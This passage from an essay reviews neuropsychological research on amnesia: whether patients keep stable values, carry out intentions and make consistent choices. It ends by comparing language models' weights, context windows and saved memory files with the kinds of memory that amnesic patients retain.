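Wearing, K.C. and H.M. all had normal memory as children, so they may have needed remembered events to form the values they later kept. Boswell's preferences are only partial evidence against this, because liking a friendly person is very different from having a principle.

Picard and colleagues (2013) examined how two people with developmental amnesia saw themselves. Halilova reports that both had a coherent view of themselves that covered many sides of their lives. Their self-views generally did not differ significantly from those of healthy people, though they tended to be slightly more positive.

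Halilova studied H.C., the woman who could describe a circus she had no memory of visiting. By the age of 30, H.C. had completed two years of college and held several jobs. Halilova asked her to rate her personality as it was then, as it had been five years earlier and as she expected it to be in five years. Healthy people usually say that they have changed more in the past than they will in the future. One explanation is that they find it harder to imagine the future than to remember the past, and mistake this difficulty for a sign that they won't change. If so, H.C. should have shown the opposite pattern, because she imagines events better than she remembers them.

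She showed the usual pattern, and did so again six months later. Each figure in the table is the total change across five personality traits.

| Who gave the ratings | Change over the past five years | Change expected over the next five |
|---|---|---|
| H.C., first test | 17 | 4 |
| 24 healthy people | 13.5 | 9.5 |
| H.C., six months later | 14 | 4 |
| 100 healthy people | 9.4 | 7.6 |

H.C. did not differ significantly from the healthy people in either experiment. Her answers on the two occasions were very similar, with a correlation of 0.81, where 1 is a perfect match. Halilova also asked H.C. to rate her social skills at different stages of her life. In the first experiment, H.C. reported significantly more improvement since high school than healthy people did. The difference was no longer significant in the second, when Halilova compared her only with the 36 people who also had fairly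 high self-esteem.

H.C. therefore has a stable idea of what she is like and believes that she has changed over time, and she formed both views despite very poor episodic memory. But the ratings cover her personality and social skills, not directly what she values, and Halilova did not check them against the opinions of H.C.'s family. When researchers asked H.C. to describe herself in a paragraph, she used general words such as "friendly" and "loyal" and gave no context. Loyalty is a value, but to know how much it matters to H.C., one would have to see what she gives up for her friends.

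H.C.'s memory loss is also incomplete, as Jon's is. In the scans Halilova cites, her hippocampi are about 30 per cent below normal volume, a smaller reduction than the 45 per cent in other reports. Even a child who forgets each day by the next morning may remember a quarrel for an hour, which might be long enough to learn from it. K.C. could remember no events at all, but he lost this ability as an adult, after years of normal memory. H.C. has had poor memory since birth but retains some. A decisive case would be someone who has been unable to remember any events since birth.

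Ordinary childhood provides some of the missing evidence. Turnbull and colleagues note that most adults' earliest memories date from ages two and a half to four, and that infants form attachments to particular adults well before then. Healthy people therefore learn whom to love at an age they later can't remember. Honesty may be different, because children might learn it partly by recalling particular lies and their consequences. To find out whether this recall is necessary, researchers would have to study how people with developmental amnesia behave when lying would benefit them, not just how they describe themselves.

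## Intentions and projects: what amnesia takes away

A liking can grow over several meetings, and a value from before an injury is already in place when the damage happens. But a person decides to buy milk this afternoon only once, and the decision is useless unless it comes back to mind at the right time. Gonen-Yaacovi and Burgess (2012), in *Prospective Memory*, explain why this is harder than an ordinary memory test. An examiner asks for the answer in a test, but a man outside a shop has to recognise on his own that this is the time to buy milk. He has also been busy since he made the decision, so he can't have kept repeating it to himself.

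He must notice that he has something to do, which psychologists call the prospective component of prospective memory, and recall what it is, which they call the retrospective component. Someone who stands in the kitchen wondering what they came for remembers that they had something to do but not what it was. Gümüsdagli, Bayen and Schaper, in *A New Multinomial Model of Prospective Memory*, also separate remembering when to act from remembering what to do. In their study, 256 people had to press one of two keys whenever certain words appeared during another task. When they changed how hard it was to learn which key went with which word, only their measure of remembering what to do changed.

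### A forgotten carton of milk

Suppose a man with severe anterograde amnesia opens the fridge at breakfast, finds the milk almost gone and decides to buy more on his walk. So far his memory is good enough. He knows from semantic memory what milk is for and which shops sell it. He wants some because his wife likes it in her tea, and he has cared about her comfort since long before his injury. He keeps the decision in working memory while he looks for his shoes.

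Then a neighbour stops him to talk about the weather, and the decision drops out of working memory, as it might for anyone. A healthy man could recover it either by remembering that he saw the empty carton, which is episodic memory, or by knowing that there is no milk in the house, which is semantic memory. The amnesic man can't form the episodic memory, and he learns new facts too slowly to pick this one up in a single morning.

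Later he passes the shop. Psychologists have two main theories of how an intention returns. The decision may have created a link between the shop and the milk, so that seeing the shop brings the milk to mind automatically. Or people may use some of their attention to watch for the right moment, which slows down whatever else they are doing. Both probably happen, depending on the task. Amnesia should cause trouble either way, because the link is a new association that he has to learn in one go, and he can't watch for a moment he has forgotten about. Healthy people seem to rely heavily on the link. In one experiment that Gonen-Yaacovi and Burgess describe, participants who had something to remember were thinking about it less than 5 per cent of the time.

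The man, who has wanted milk all along, may go into the shop anyway, out of habit, and realise that he must have come for something. He knows what people usually buy, so he goes home with bread. If he happens to buy milk, he may forget that he did and set out again an hour later, unless he opens the fridge and sees it.

### A few hours without new memories

Patients with permanent amnesia are not ideal for testing this account, because many of them also have frontal lobe damage, which can disrupt intentions in a different way. *Prospective Memory Impairment and Executive Dysfunction in Prefrontal Lobe Damaged Patients* describes two people, G.P. and V.B., who had trouble carrying out intentions in daily life after accidents injured the front of the brain. In one test they had to act once a certain time had passed. G.P. never started without a prompt, and V.B. remembered only once that something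 was due, while healthy people remembered 3.6 times on average. But both knew what they were supposed to do. After a prompt from the examiner, G.P. carried out 15 actions correctly, compared with a healthy average of 15.3, and V.B. recalled 13.5, compared with 14.4.

Transient global amnesia, a sudden and severe loss of memory that clears up by itself, lets researchers study memory loss with much less of this complication. Sealy, Tiller and Johnson, in *Transient Global Amnesia*, give 24 hours as its upper limit and note that most patients are over 50. Most attacks last four to eight hours, according to the French medical newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin. During an attack, people lose new information within minutes and may also lose some older memories, usually from the past five years. Their working memory and language generally stay normal, and they can even learn new skills (Larner, 2022,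 *Investigation of TGA (1)*). Afterwards their memory recovers, apart from a permanent gap around the attack.

*Can we remember future actions yet forget the last two minutes?* (2011) reports on 38 people tested during attacks, using a task designed to score noticing and recall separately. The researchers also measured memory for new events, executive functions (the abilities people use to plan and control their actions), anxiety and mood. The patients were impaired at both parts of prospective memory, but more so at recalling what they had to do. Those who did worse at this recall also tended to have worse memory for new events. Their executive functions were largely normal. The researchers concluded that prospective memory can fail mainly because a person can't form new memories.

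G.P. and V.B. had the opposite problem, so it is unlikely that recalling an intention is simply the harder half of the task for everyone. In *An Impairment of Prospective Memory in Mild Alzheimer's Disease*, people with the disease resembled the patients with transient amnesia. They remembered that they had something to do more often than they remembered what it was, while healthy older people did equally well at both.

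However, Larner cites an analysis of 25 studies that found some reduction in executive functions during transient global amnesia, as well as memory loss. The condition also makes it hard to learn new facts, not just to remember new events, so we can't tell from the 2011 experiment which kind of memory an intention needs. The man in the milk example could have managed with either, but he lacked the ability to learn something quickly from a single occasion.

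People having an attack typically repeat the same questions. Larner describes a 58-year-old woman who arrived at a hospital in distress, repeating one question, and couldn't remember whether her mother was alive. She recovered after about six hours. She later had a second attack during a brain recording. She again kept asking the same questions and didn't know where she was or how she had got there.

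She could keep worrying without remembering that she had worried before. She forgot each answer within minutes, but the room still looked unfamiliar, so she had the same reason to ask again. Patient B.'s flight from the hospital may have worked the same way. H.M.'s unease about his parents, by contrast, was gone by the next day, perhaps because nothing around him in Boston brought it back.

Another typical question, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin, is "What was I supposed to do today?" A patient could ask this without remembering that he had a plan, because he knows that he usually has things to do. The question therefore doesn't show that he has lost only the plan's content. Similar general knowledge may have helped some patients in the 2011 experiment, since a person taking a test can guess that the examiner expects something from him. If so, their noticing was even worse than it appeared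 from their scores.

### Practice and reminders

Some intentions recur, such as taking vitamins every evening at eight. Meier, Fanger and colleagues (2019), in *Amnesic patients have residual prospective memory capacities*, tested whether people with severe amnesia could learn a recurring intention through practice. The patients sorted strings of letters into words and non-words while trying to remember a separate instruction. Whenever they forgot it, the researchers told them so at once, which also reminded them of the instruction. The patients did worse than healthy people overall, but they improved significantly between the first half of the session and the second.

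A second experiment, in which the main task was to tell visual patterns apart, produced the same improvement. When the researchers brought the patients back 24 hours later and at first gave no feedback, their performance collapsed. After a single reminder, it returned to the level they had reached by the end of the first day.

Something from the first day probably survived overnight, since the patients did not have to build up their performance again from the start, but it was too weak to prompt them by itself. Practice at the visual task may explain part of the recovery, because a patient who finds that task easier has more attention to spare for the extra instruction. Either way, the patients could follow an intention the next day only with help from someone else, though they needed very little.

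A device can sometimes do this job. *Smartwatch aids time-based prospective memory in Korsakoff syndrome* (Lloyd, Oudman and colleagues, 2019) reported that a watch helped one patient to do things at set times. *Smartwatch reminders are as effective as verbal reminders* (Smits, Oudman and colleagues, 2022) found that a watch helped three patients as much as reminders from a person did. Three patients are too few to show that this works for most people with Korsakoff's syndrome. But a timely message removes the need to notice when to act, and if it also names the task, the patient doesn't have to recall what to do.

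### Clive Wearing's diary

Soon after his illness, Clive Wearing began writing down that he was awake, first on scraps of paper and then in a notebook. Sacks quotes entries from a single afternoon. Wearing wrote that he was "properly awake" at 2.10, "finally awake" at 2.14 and "completely awake" at 2.35. That evening he wrote that he had woken for the first time at 9.40, "despite my previous claims", then crossed this out and recorded another awakening at 10.35. He filled hundreds of pages with such entries, and by 2005 the diary ran to scores of volumes.

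Sacks is not fully reliable. According to *The Lies and Falsifications of Oliver Sacks*, the writer Rachel Aviv found admissions in his private journals that he made up details in some of his most famous work. But the examples are from other books, and the evidence for the diary doesn't depend on him. In a film from the publisher Macmillan that includes a 1998 interview with Wearing, a speaker who knows Wearing's daily life well describes the same behaviour. Wearing would write "awake first time" at 10.50, see a matching entry from 10.48, decide that he had not really been awake then and score it out. If the diary was not in front of him, he wrote on whatever was there.

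The speaker calls this an "inner compulsion" to record a momentous event. The motive lasted for years, but Wearing couldn't remember acting on it, so writing an entry never satisfied it for long. Whenever he again felt that he had just woken up, he had a fresh reason to write it down, so he didn't have to carry an intention from one entry to the next. The urge receded while he was talking, playing the piano or out for a walk.

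Memory loss is only part of the explanation, since most people with severe amnesia don't keep a diary like this. His psychologists attributed it to a delusion, while the speaker in the film suggests, more mildly, that waking up was his way of describing what it is like to have no memory. But someone who meant it only as a comparison would have little reason to cross out the earlier entries. Amnesia more plausibly explains the repetition, since a man with the same delusion and a normal memory would presumably have remembered announcing his awakening two minutes before.

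### Why a project needs a record

Two people may be equally eager to paint their fences, though one has finished half and the other hasn't started. They should do different things next, but neither can work out what from the desire alone. Each also needs some record of what they have done. Acting on a standing value doesn't require such a record, since the woman offered a cigarette could refuse it without recalling any earlier refusal.

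A record of what has been done can exist outside memory. A half-painted fence, for example, shows where to continue. The speaker in the film mentions that Wearing often played patience, which is a small project with several steps. He could continue a game after forgetting every move he had made, because he could see most of what he needed to know from the cards on the table. Taking a tablet leaves no visible record, so a patient who forgets taking it can't check unless he keeps the tablets in a box with a compartment for each day.

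A written record helps patients only if they trust it. Each page of Wearing's diary had entries in his own handwriting showing that he had been awake a few minutes earlier, but he refused to believe them. N.A., by contrast, trusted the note he found in his pocket and could act on it. Patients also have to think of looking at the record. A diary with Friday's appointment in it won't help a woman who doesn't open it on Friday, so an alarm may be more useful to her than a better diary.

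### Routines, carers and school

Seven years after his illness, Wearing moved to a small country home and slowly learned his way around it. Sacks reports that he could walk alone to the dining room or the bathroom, but was lost if he stopped on the way to think. He could make his wife coffee and go straight to the cups, milk and sugar, though he couldn't say where they were. Procedural memory let him complete a short series of steps like these as long as everything stayed in its usual place. Outside the home, he would have been lost on his own.

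His wife managed the long project of moving him. According to Penguin's *Deborah Wearing*, a page about her memoir, he spent seven years in the London hospital where the ambulance first took him, because there was nowhere else for him to go. She searched for somewhere better. He may well have wanted to leave as much as she wanted him to, but he could not have kept track of which places she had already tried.

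H.C. has managed more for herself. Davidson, Drouin and colleagues (2012) report in *Memory as Social Glue* that she finished an ordinary school and went on to college. A school supplies much of what a person with amnesia lacks. It has a timetable and teachers who know what the class covered last week, and its exams mostly test facts, which H.C. can learn, rather than memories of particular lessons. She organises her social life with a smartphone. She has had poor memory since infancy, so she may also have had more practice at working around it than someone who became amnesic at 30.

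### Making and keeping friends

Friendship depends on a standing value, but it also has some features of a project. A friend has to remember who someone is, what they last talked about and what has changed since then. Davidson and colleagues give the example of a patient who asks how a friend's father is and is told again that he died last year.

Davidson and colleagues studied how amnesia affects close relationships. They gave a standard questionnaire on such relationships to the families of K.C. and D.A., and to H.C. herself, and checked H.C.'s answers with her mother and fiancé. They compared the men with 20 healthy older men and H.C. with 18 healthy young women. The activity score in the table covers visits to neighbours, volunteering, and religious and social groups, and runs from 1 (several times a week) to 7 (never).

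| Patient | Close relationships | Healthy average | New close friends since onset | Healthy average, same period | Activity score | Healthy average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K.C. | 5 | 9.7 | 0 | 5.1 | 7 | 3.4 |
| D.A. | 6 | 9.7 | 1 | 3.4 | 7 | 3.4 |
| H.C. | 7 | 8.1 | does not apply | does not apply | 7 | 4.5 |

K.C. had been amnesic for about 30 years and D.A. for almost 20. Immediate family made up 80 per cent of K.C.'s close relationships and over 80 per cent of D.A.'s, compared with about half for the healthy men. Two of H.C.'s close relationships were with people outside her family, and she was engaged to one of them. Only the low activity scores of K.C. and D.A. differed significantly from normal. K.C. had made no new close friends, but this is less striking than it looks, because some of the healthy men hadn't either.

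The old relationships had lasted well. K.C.'s family rated them about as close as the healthy men rated their own, and D.A. still valued his wife, children and friends. This is what one would expect if amnesia spares existing attachments but interferes with forming new ones. But the study can't show that memory loss was the cause. K.C.'s change of personality may also have lost him friends, since he now rarely started a conversation. People who seldom go out also have few chances to meet anyone.

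Other patients have done better. Davidson and colleagues cite the case of Angie, a woman with dense amnesia who formed several close relationships after her injury and remarried. N.A. lost his old friends but became popular at his day centre. H.M. and certain residents of his nursing home came to prefer each other's company. Angie's case alone shows that severe amnesia doesn't rule out new and lasting relationships. In a marriage, though, the other person can remember the plans, quarrels and birthdays for both of them.

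### Whose goal is it?

In Bratman's terms, a patient who settles a question himself and then records the answer in his phone has formed the intention, and the phone only stores it. One might doubt that his plans are still his if they exist only in a phone or in his wife's head, but healthy people write things down too, and nobody thinks a dental appointment stops being theirs once they have put it in a calendar and forgotten it.

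The answer is different when someone else makes the decision. K.C. swam and played pool every week through a local programme for people with brain injuries. If staff chose swimming and K.C. was happy to go, the activity suited his wishes, but the plan belonged to the staff. He could still make it partly his own by agreeing to it each week for reasons he understood. Deborah Wearing's search for a better home served her husband's interests, but it was not his project at all, since he neither began nor directed it.

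Relying on outside support makes patients easier to mislead. Suppose a man with amnesia finds a note telling him to lend his savings to his brother. If he has always distrusted his brother, he may throw it away, so his old values still give him some protection. If the two have always been close, he may follow the note, even if his brother wrote it. A healthy man would probably remember that he had never decided to lend the money, but the amnesic man can only judge whether the note sounds like him, so a good forgery could fool him.

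## Whether preferences stay consistent without the hippocampus

Amnesia could leave someone with lasting values but make the choices he bases on them erratic, in which case his goals would survive but be less useful to him. For example, he can trust his judgment of whether a note sounds like him only if he would judge it much the same way tomorrow.

Researchers often test for erratic preferences by looking for cycles. Preferences are transitive if someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Suppose a woman picks a Rolo over a Bounty, a Bounty over a Mars bar, and a Mars bar over a Rolo. Her choices form a cycle, so they don't show which bar she likes best. A trader could also exploit her by charging a small fee for each swap to a bar she prefers, because after three swaps she would have her original bar and less money.

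Three bars make three pairs, and she can choose either bar in each pair, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible patterns. Six match the six ways of ranking three bars, and the other two are cycles, one in each direction. If she tossed a coin for every pair, all eight patterns would be equally likely, and she would produce a cycle 25 per cent of the time. Someone who always followed one ranking would never produce a cycle.

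### Twenty chocolate bars

Enkavi, Weber and colleagues (2017), in *Evidence for hippocampal dependence of value-based decisions*, counted such cycles in three groups. Thirty-one patients had epilepsy of the medial temporal lobe and damage to one hippocampus or both. Another 30 had epilepsy that began elsewhere in the brain, which helped control for the effects of seizures and medication. The other 30 participants were healthy. Everyone chose one bar from each of the 190 possible pairs of 20 chocolate bars, knowing that they would receive their choice from one randomly selected pair. For comparison, they also picked the larger number in pairs drawn from one to 20.

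Twenty bars contain 1,140 different sets of three. The table gives the percentage of sets in which people's choices formed a cycle.

| Group | Chocolate, average | Chocolate, median | Numbers, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medial temporal lobe epilepsy | 6.07% | 4.56% | 0.50% |
| Epilepsy elsewhere | 3.37% | 2.72% | 1.00% |
| Healthy people | 2.75% | 2.94% | 0.14% |

The patients with medial temporal damage averaged about 69 cycles each, and the healthy people about 31. The patients' average is well above their median because some of them were much less consistent than others. The number task produced no comparable difference between the groups.

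Patients with more damage also tended to produce more cycles. Using scans of 16 patients with damage on one side, the researchers estimated the damage by dividing the difference in volume between each patient's two hippocampi by their total volume. This measure had a correlation of 0.676 with the number of cycles.

To estimate how unreliable the patients' choices were, Enkavi and colleagues simulated people whose sense of a bar's value was partly random:

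perceived value = (1 − α) × true value + α × random noise

The patients' cycles matched an α of about 0.3, so roughly 30 per cent of the value they acted on was noise. Noise of this size mostly affects choices between things a person likes about equally. Suppose that true values and noise both run from 0 to 10. If a man values one bar at 8 and another at 3, their true values contribute 5.6 and 2.1 to what he perceives. Noise can add at most 3 to either, so he always perceives the better bar as worth more. If he values the bars at 6 and 5, their true values contribute 4.2 and 3.5, and noise reverses their order about 29 per cent of the time. The full model also makes the final choice partly a matter of chance.

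Forgetting earlier choices during the task doesn't explain why the patients made more cycles than the other groups. A healthy person who remembers picking the Rolo over the Bounty, and the Bounty over the Mars, could use those memories to stay consistent. If people did this, they should have become more consistent as the session went on and they had more choices to remember, but they didn't. Cycles were more common when the three choices were further apart, as you would expect if people forget, but this was equally true of the patients and the other groups. Carelessness doesn't explain the difference either, since the patients took longer to choose than the others did.

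These patients were not profoundly amnesic, however. Twenty-two of the 31 had damage on only one side, and people with this kind of epilepsy vary widely in how well they remember. The number task was also much easier than the chocolate task, and many people made no mistakes on it. The patients may therefore have had trouble with any difficult choice, not just choices about what they liked.

### Familiar foods and severe amnesia

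Bakkour and colleagues (2019), in *The hippocampus supports deliberation during value-based decisions*, tested six people with severe amnesia and 14 healthy people, using a harder comparison task. Each person rated 30 foods from 0 to 10 and then chose between them in 210 pairs. The researchers left out any food a person could not name. In the comparison task, people judged whether a cloud of flickering dots contained more blue or yellow dots. Some clouds were almost evenly mixed, so this task included hard decisions too.

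The patients did as well as the healthy people on the dots, and as quickly. On the foods, the patients' choices clearly followed their own ratings, but less closely than the healthy people's did, and took almost twice as long. The extra time did not make their choices more consistent with their ratings.

This makes it less likely that the patients have a general problem with difficult decisions. It also shows that severely amnesic people can act on preferences without remembering having stated them, since nobody could hold 30 ratings in working memory. But the patients' initial ratings may have been less precise. If a man rates soup at 7 when he would usually say 5, his later choices will seem to contradict his preferences even if he chooses consistently. That could explain some of the apparent randomness, but not why the patients were so slow.

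The researchers also scanned 30 healthy young people as they made similar decisions. The longer someone took to choose between two foods, the more active their hippocampus was, and this link was stronger for foods than for dots. Bakkour and colleagues suggest that people use the hippocampus to come up with reasons for preferring one food to another, and that the patients kept looking for such reasons without finding them.

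### Rewards with an uncertain outcome

Hippocampal damage doesn't make every decision about rewards less reliable. Researchers gave several tasks to 19 people with autoimmune limbic encephalitis, a rare disease that often shrinks the hippocampus. In one, people saw dots that showed roughly where a hidden circle lay, along with the number of credits they could win by locating it. They decided whether to accept the offer. The patients took uncertainty about the circle's location into account as much as healthy people did, but the number of credits influenced them less. Those with smaller hippocampi tended to respond less to the credits.

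When the same patients decided whether to squeeze a handle to earn virtual apples, they weighed the reward against the effort normally. In another task that combined credits, effort and uncertainty, the reward again influenced patients less than healthy people when the circle's location was uncertain. Only eight patients took part in this task, so the result is tentative. Most of the patients also had fairly mild memory problems. On a general cognitive test, the patients averaged 93 out of 100, compared with 98 for the healthy people.

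The patients evidently still wanted rewards, but they had difficulty combining the size of a reward with the chance of missing it. *Hippocampal damage disrupts the latent decision-making processes underlying approach-avoidance conflict processing* reports a similarly narrow problem in people with hippocampal damage. They learned which images won points and which lost them about as well as healthy people did, and they responded normally to pairs of winning images and pairs of losing ones. But they approached pairs with one of each more often than healthy people did.

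This may help explain why K.C.'s choices about delayed money were so orderly. Sums of money are easy to compare, whereas someone looking at a picture of a chocolate bar has to judge for themselves how much they would enjoy it.

### Wavering preferences and circular ones

Counting cycles has another weakness, because cycles can arise in two ways. A woman's preferences might really be circular, so that she always chooses the Mars over the Rolo, the Rolo over the Bounty, and the Bounty over the Mars. Or she might always have a ranking, but one that shifts a little from moment to moment, so that choices she makes at different times sometimes form a cycle. Enkavi's patients saw each pair only once, so we can't tell from their results which of these happened.

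Researchers have separated wavering preferences from circular ones in people with damage to the ventromedial frontal lobe, which some link to steep discounting of later rewards. Henri-Bhargava et al. (2012), in *Ventromedial frontal lobe damage disrupts the accuracy but not the speed*, describe an earlier study in which such patients made more circular choices between famous people, colours and foods. Yu, Dana and Kable (2022), in *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, asked whether such choices reflected wavering or true circularity. They tested 13 people with ventromedial damage, ten with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobes and 20 healthy people. Everyone chose between pairs drawn from five artworks, five brands of chocolate or five gambles. They saw each pair 15 times, nearly all of them over two sessions on different days.

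If a person follows some ranking at every choice, however often the ranking changes, the probabilities of her choices must satisfy this rule for any three items:

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

Suppose a person chooses A over B 80 per cent of the time and B over C 80 per cent of the time. If her choices come from a mixture of rankings, she must choose A over C at least 60 per cent of the time. If she does so only 10 per cent of the time, the sum 0.8 + 0.8 − 0.1 is 1.5, which exceeds the maximum of 1, so no mixture of rankings could produce her choices.

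Yu and colleagues tested each person separately on artworks, chocolate and gambles. The patients with ventromedial damage never significantly broke the rule in 39 tests, whereas the healthy people broke it in five of 60. Yet the patients were more variable. On a separate set of items that they saw only once per pair, 9.9 per cent of their choices went against their own overall ranking, compared with 5.7 per cent for healthy people. (These percentages count single choices and not sets of three, so they are not comparable with Enkavi's.)

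Passing this test doesn't prove that someone has stable preferences, because a person who tossed a coin for every choice would also pass easily (0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 is only 0.5). Better evidence comes from how often the patients repeated their choices. Four patients had made unusually many circular choices, but for some pairs, three of them still chose the same item all 15 times. Their preferences varied only when the options were close.

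A 2023 review, *Economic and social values in the brain*, notes that inconsistency after ventromedial damage is small when researchers find it at all, and that patients with this damage still make decisions readily. The amnesic patients who chose between foods were much slower than healthy people, which suggests that hippocampal and ventromedial damage disrupt choices in different ways. Amnesic patients' preferences may also be variable without being circular, but researchers would have to give them the same pairs many times to establish that.

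### Noisy access, fresh construction or no stable values

Amnesic patients might choose erratically because they have stable values but consult them less precisely. They might also work out what each option is worth afresh every time, with fewer memories to help them. Or they might have no stable values at all, which would most weaken the idea that goals survive amnesia.

People with no stable values should produce cycles about 25 per cent of the time, not 6 per cent, and their choices should not follow their own ratings. Their preferences should also change from week to week. The chocolate and food experiments did not retest preferences weeks later, but *I Know What I Like* (Halpern, Ly and colleagues, 2008) did so in people with Alzheimer's disease. The patients' preferences among paintings were about as stable over two weeks as those of people without the disease, although the patients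 had no explicit memory of the paintings.

Graham, Stockinger and Leder (2013), in *An Island of Stability*, extended this to more severe cases. They asked 18 patients and 15 healthy people to rank sets of eight pictures by preference, and to do so again two weeks later. When shown an old picture beside a new one, the patients picked the old one 51 per cent of the time, no better than guessing, while the healthy people picked it 76 per cent of the time.

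If someone arranged eight pictures at random both times, each would move by an average of about 2.6 places. In the patients' orderings, painted landscapes moved by an average of 1.5 places and painted portraits by 1.9, and neither figure differed significantly from the healthy people's. The patients' orderings were significantly less stable than the healthy people's only for photographs of faces, which moved by 2.2 places compared with 1.6.

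Kliem, Forster and Leder (2022) found a more mixed result with 15 patients and 15 healthy people in *Aesthetic Preference for Negatively-Valenced Artworks Remains Stable in Pathological Aging*. The table shows how far pictures moved, on average, in two weeks.

| Mood of the artworks | Patients | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | 1.11 places | 1.10 places |
| Positive | 1.68 places | 1.20 places |
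| Neutral | 2.27 places | 1.32 places |

The patients' order for neutral pictures was close to random, but their order for unpleasant ones was as stable as other people's. Kliem and colleagues suggest that patients may keep an emotional response to negative pictures even when they forget the pictures themselves. These studies show that some preferences can last for weeks in people who can't recognise what they are judging, but they can't isolate the effect of hippocampal damage, because Alzheimer's disease damages much more than the hippocampus. Healthy people's preferences also vary somewhat. *How Stable Are Human Aesthetic Preferences Across the Lifespan?* cites a study in which students rated the attractiveness of faces twice, a week apart, and the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.74.

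The evidence therefore counts against the idea that these patients have no stable values. It is harder to tell whether they have noisy access to stored values or construct new ones for each choice. *Decisions bias future choices by modifying hippocampal associative memories* contrasts the traditional economic view, in which people choose by remembering what each option is worth, with the view that choosing can itself change those remembered values. Many psychologists go further and think people partly construct a value when they need it. *Influences of familiarity and recollection on value-based decision-making* gives the example of someone deciding where to have dinner, who recalls a wonderful meal at a restaurant or the indigestion that followed. A man with amnesia can't recall the meal, but he may know that he likes spicy food or get a good feeling from the restaurant's name.

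The slow food choices fit this account, since constructing a value from too little material could take a long time. So does the finding that people's liking for something they chose changes only if they remember choosing it. In healthy people, *Cognitive dissonance resolution depends on episodic memory* linked this change to activity in the left hippocampus while they rated the items again, as expected if they were using the memory at that moment. But noisy access to a stored value could also slow decisions, and Bakkour and colleagues offer their own explanation of the patients' slowness only tentatively. No experiment here settles the question, but construction is somewhat more likely, at least for close decisions.

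The difference matters less for enduring goals than it might seem, because if patients construct their preferences afresh and still choose mostly consistently, they must be using something that lasts, such as facts about what they like or conditioned responses. Either way, preferences between nearly equal options are the most likely to change. A man with amnesia may waver between two chocolate bars but always refuse a food he hates.

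Inconsistent preferences could cost a man with amnesia more money than they cost other people. Suppose a healthy woman pays to swap a Mars bar for a Rolo, then feels like paying to swap back. She will probably remember the first payment and stop. A man with amnesia might pay again and again, unless he keeps the receipts and checks them.

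## How a language model without memory resembles an amnesic patient

A language model also starts each conversation with no trace of the earlier ones, unless something saves a record. Since 2023 several AI researchers have compared such models to people with amnesia. The comparison is relevant to goals only if the parts of a model that last between conversations do roughly the same job as the kinds of memory that patients keep.

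### What lasts between conversations

A company builds a language model by training it on an enormous amount of text. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to text. The company then runs the model for its users, and each run, with its own conversation or task, is called an instance. *From Observation to Intervention* (Salehjahromi, Zadegan and colleagues, 2026) points out that ordinary use does not normally change the weights. So an instance that starts on Friday has the same weights as one that ran on Monday.

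Everything else an instance can draw on is in its context window, the text it can take into account at one time. The window contains the user's messages, the model's replies so far and any documents the user has added. The model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, processing all the text so far before it adds the next. According to *The Narrative Continuity Test* (Natangelo, 2025), software has to resend the whole conversation to the model for every reply. H.M. would have been in a similar position if he had reread a transcript of the conversation each time before he spoke.

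Each new conversation starts a new instance with a new context window. If a woman mentions on Monday that she is allergic to nuts, the instance she talks to on Friday has no information about the allergy unless a person or a program saved it.

### Comparing the parts

| Part of the system | Closest human counterpart | What they share | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Semantic and procedural memory | They supply facts and skills without any recollection of learning them | Patients go on learning a little, but the weights stay the same |
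| Context window | Working memory | They hold material for the task at hand and then lose it | The window can hold vastly more, word for word |
| Saved files | A patient's notes | They store what would otherwise disappear | Software can add the files to every conversation automatically |

The weights match semantic memory well in one respect, which is that a model can state that Paris is the capital of France without any record of the texts it learned this from. But the same weights enable it to write a sonnet or a program, which is more like a skill. Brain damage can impair memory for facts and spare skills, or the reverse, because different parts of the brain support them. Salehjahromi and colleagues describe information in a model as spread across many components, and they warn against calling a component an artificial hippocampus merely because it helps with retrieval.

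The comparison is weaker for learning, where a model without saved records has a more complete amnesia than any of the patients. H.M. improved at mirror drawing over three days, and Boswell came to like people he could not remember meeting. A model's weights would not change after a thousand conversations with a rude user. A model can adapt within a conversation, such as by copying a format from a few examples, but that adaptation does not carry over to the next instance.

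The context window resembles working memory because it is temporary, but it is far larger. A person can hold a phone number in mind, whereas some models can take in an entire codebase or a year of chat history, according to *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026). An instruction also stays in the window however often the subject changes, until the window is full, whereas the man who wanted milk forgot his decision when a neighbour stopped to talk.

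But models don't always make good use of what is in the window. Ding and colleagues cite evidence that they often overlook information in the middle of a long text. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) tested 39 models on information that changes, such as a patient's blood pressure over a day in hospital. When given the most material, the models correctly gave the original value 25 per cent of the time and the latest value only 3 per cent of the time. People usually have the opposite problem, because new information tends to displace old.

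The window also serves some of the functions of episodic memory. Many models rely on attention, a mechanism for drawing on particular items from earlier in a text. *Sequence-to-Sequence Models with Attention Mechanistically Map to the Architecture of Human Memory* (2025) found that removing attention from small models made them recall lists about as poorly as people with medial temporal amnesia, though larger models could do the task without it. Unlike K.C., an instance with a long window can look up what it did hours earlier, at the start of a long task, so it is hardly amnesic during that task.

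Looking up a record differs from recalling an event one lived through. In *Elements of Episodic Memory* (2024), Boyle and Blomkvist suggest the term "event memory" for AI systems that store details of past events. Such a system may not understand that the events are past, or be aware of itself as the one remembering them. Using this term avoids implying that a stored log gives a model everything K.C. lost.

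The closest match is between a model's saved files and a patient's written notes. In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* (2026), Loomba and Leong describe an AI system that "remembers" its user as one designed to read selected notes. N.A. did much the same when he searched his pockets for the question he wanted to ask. Notes can also fail both the model and the patient in the same way, by going unread. Natangelo gives the example of a user who mentions a food allergy in one session and asks for help with meals four sessions later. Even if the allergy is on file, the record doesn't help unless the software retrieves it. An appointment written in a diary likewise doesn't help a patient who doesn't open it.

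But patients usually write their own notes, or know who does. *A Durable Synthesis of You* (Gaertner, 2026) describes a memory log in a Google demonstration that nobody wrote. Software had assembled it from passing remarks over months of chats, so it recorded what the software had inferred the user meant. The demonstration was for a tool that Google launched in March 2026 to move such logs from other companies' assistants into its own, Gemini. Moving a log this way is a little like giving H.M.'s diary to K.C. and having him carry on from it, since the new assistant has the old notes but different weights.

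*Cognitive Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, differs from the table in counting external databases as a model's long-term memory. On that view, a model with a good database doesn't have amnesia, whereas in the table's terms it has amnesia and good notes. For goals, the label matters less than whether the right information is in the context window when the instance has to act.

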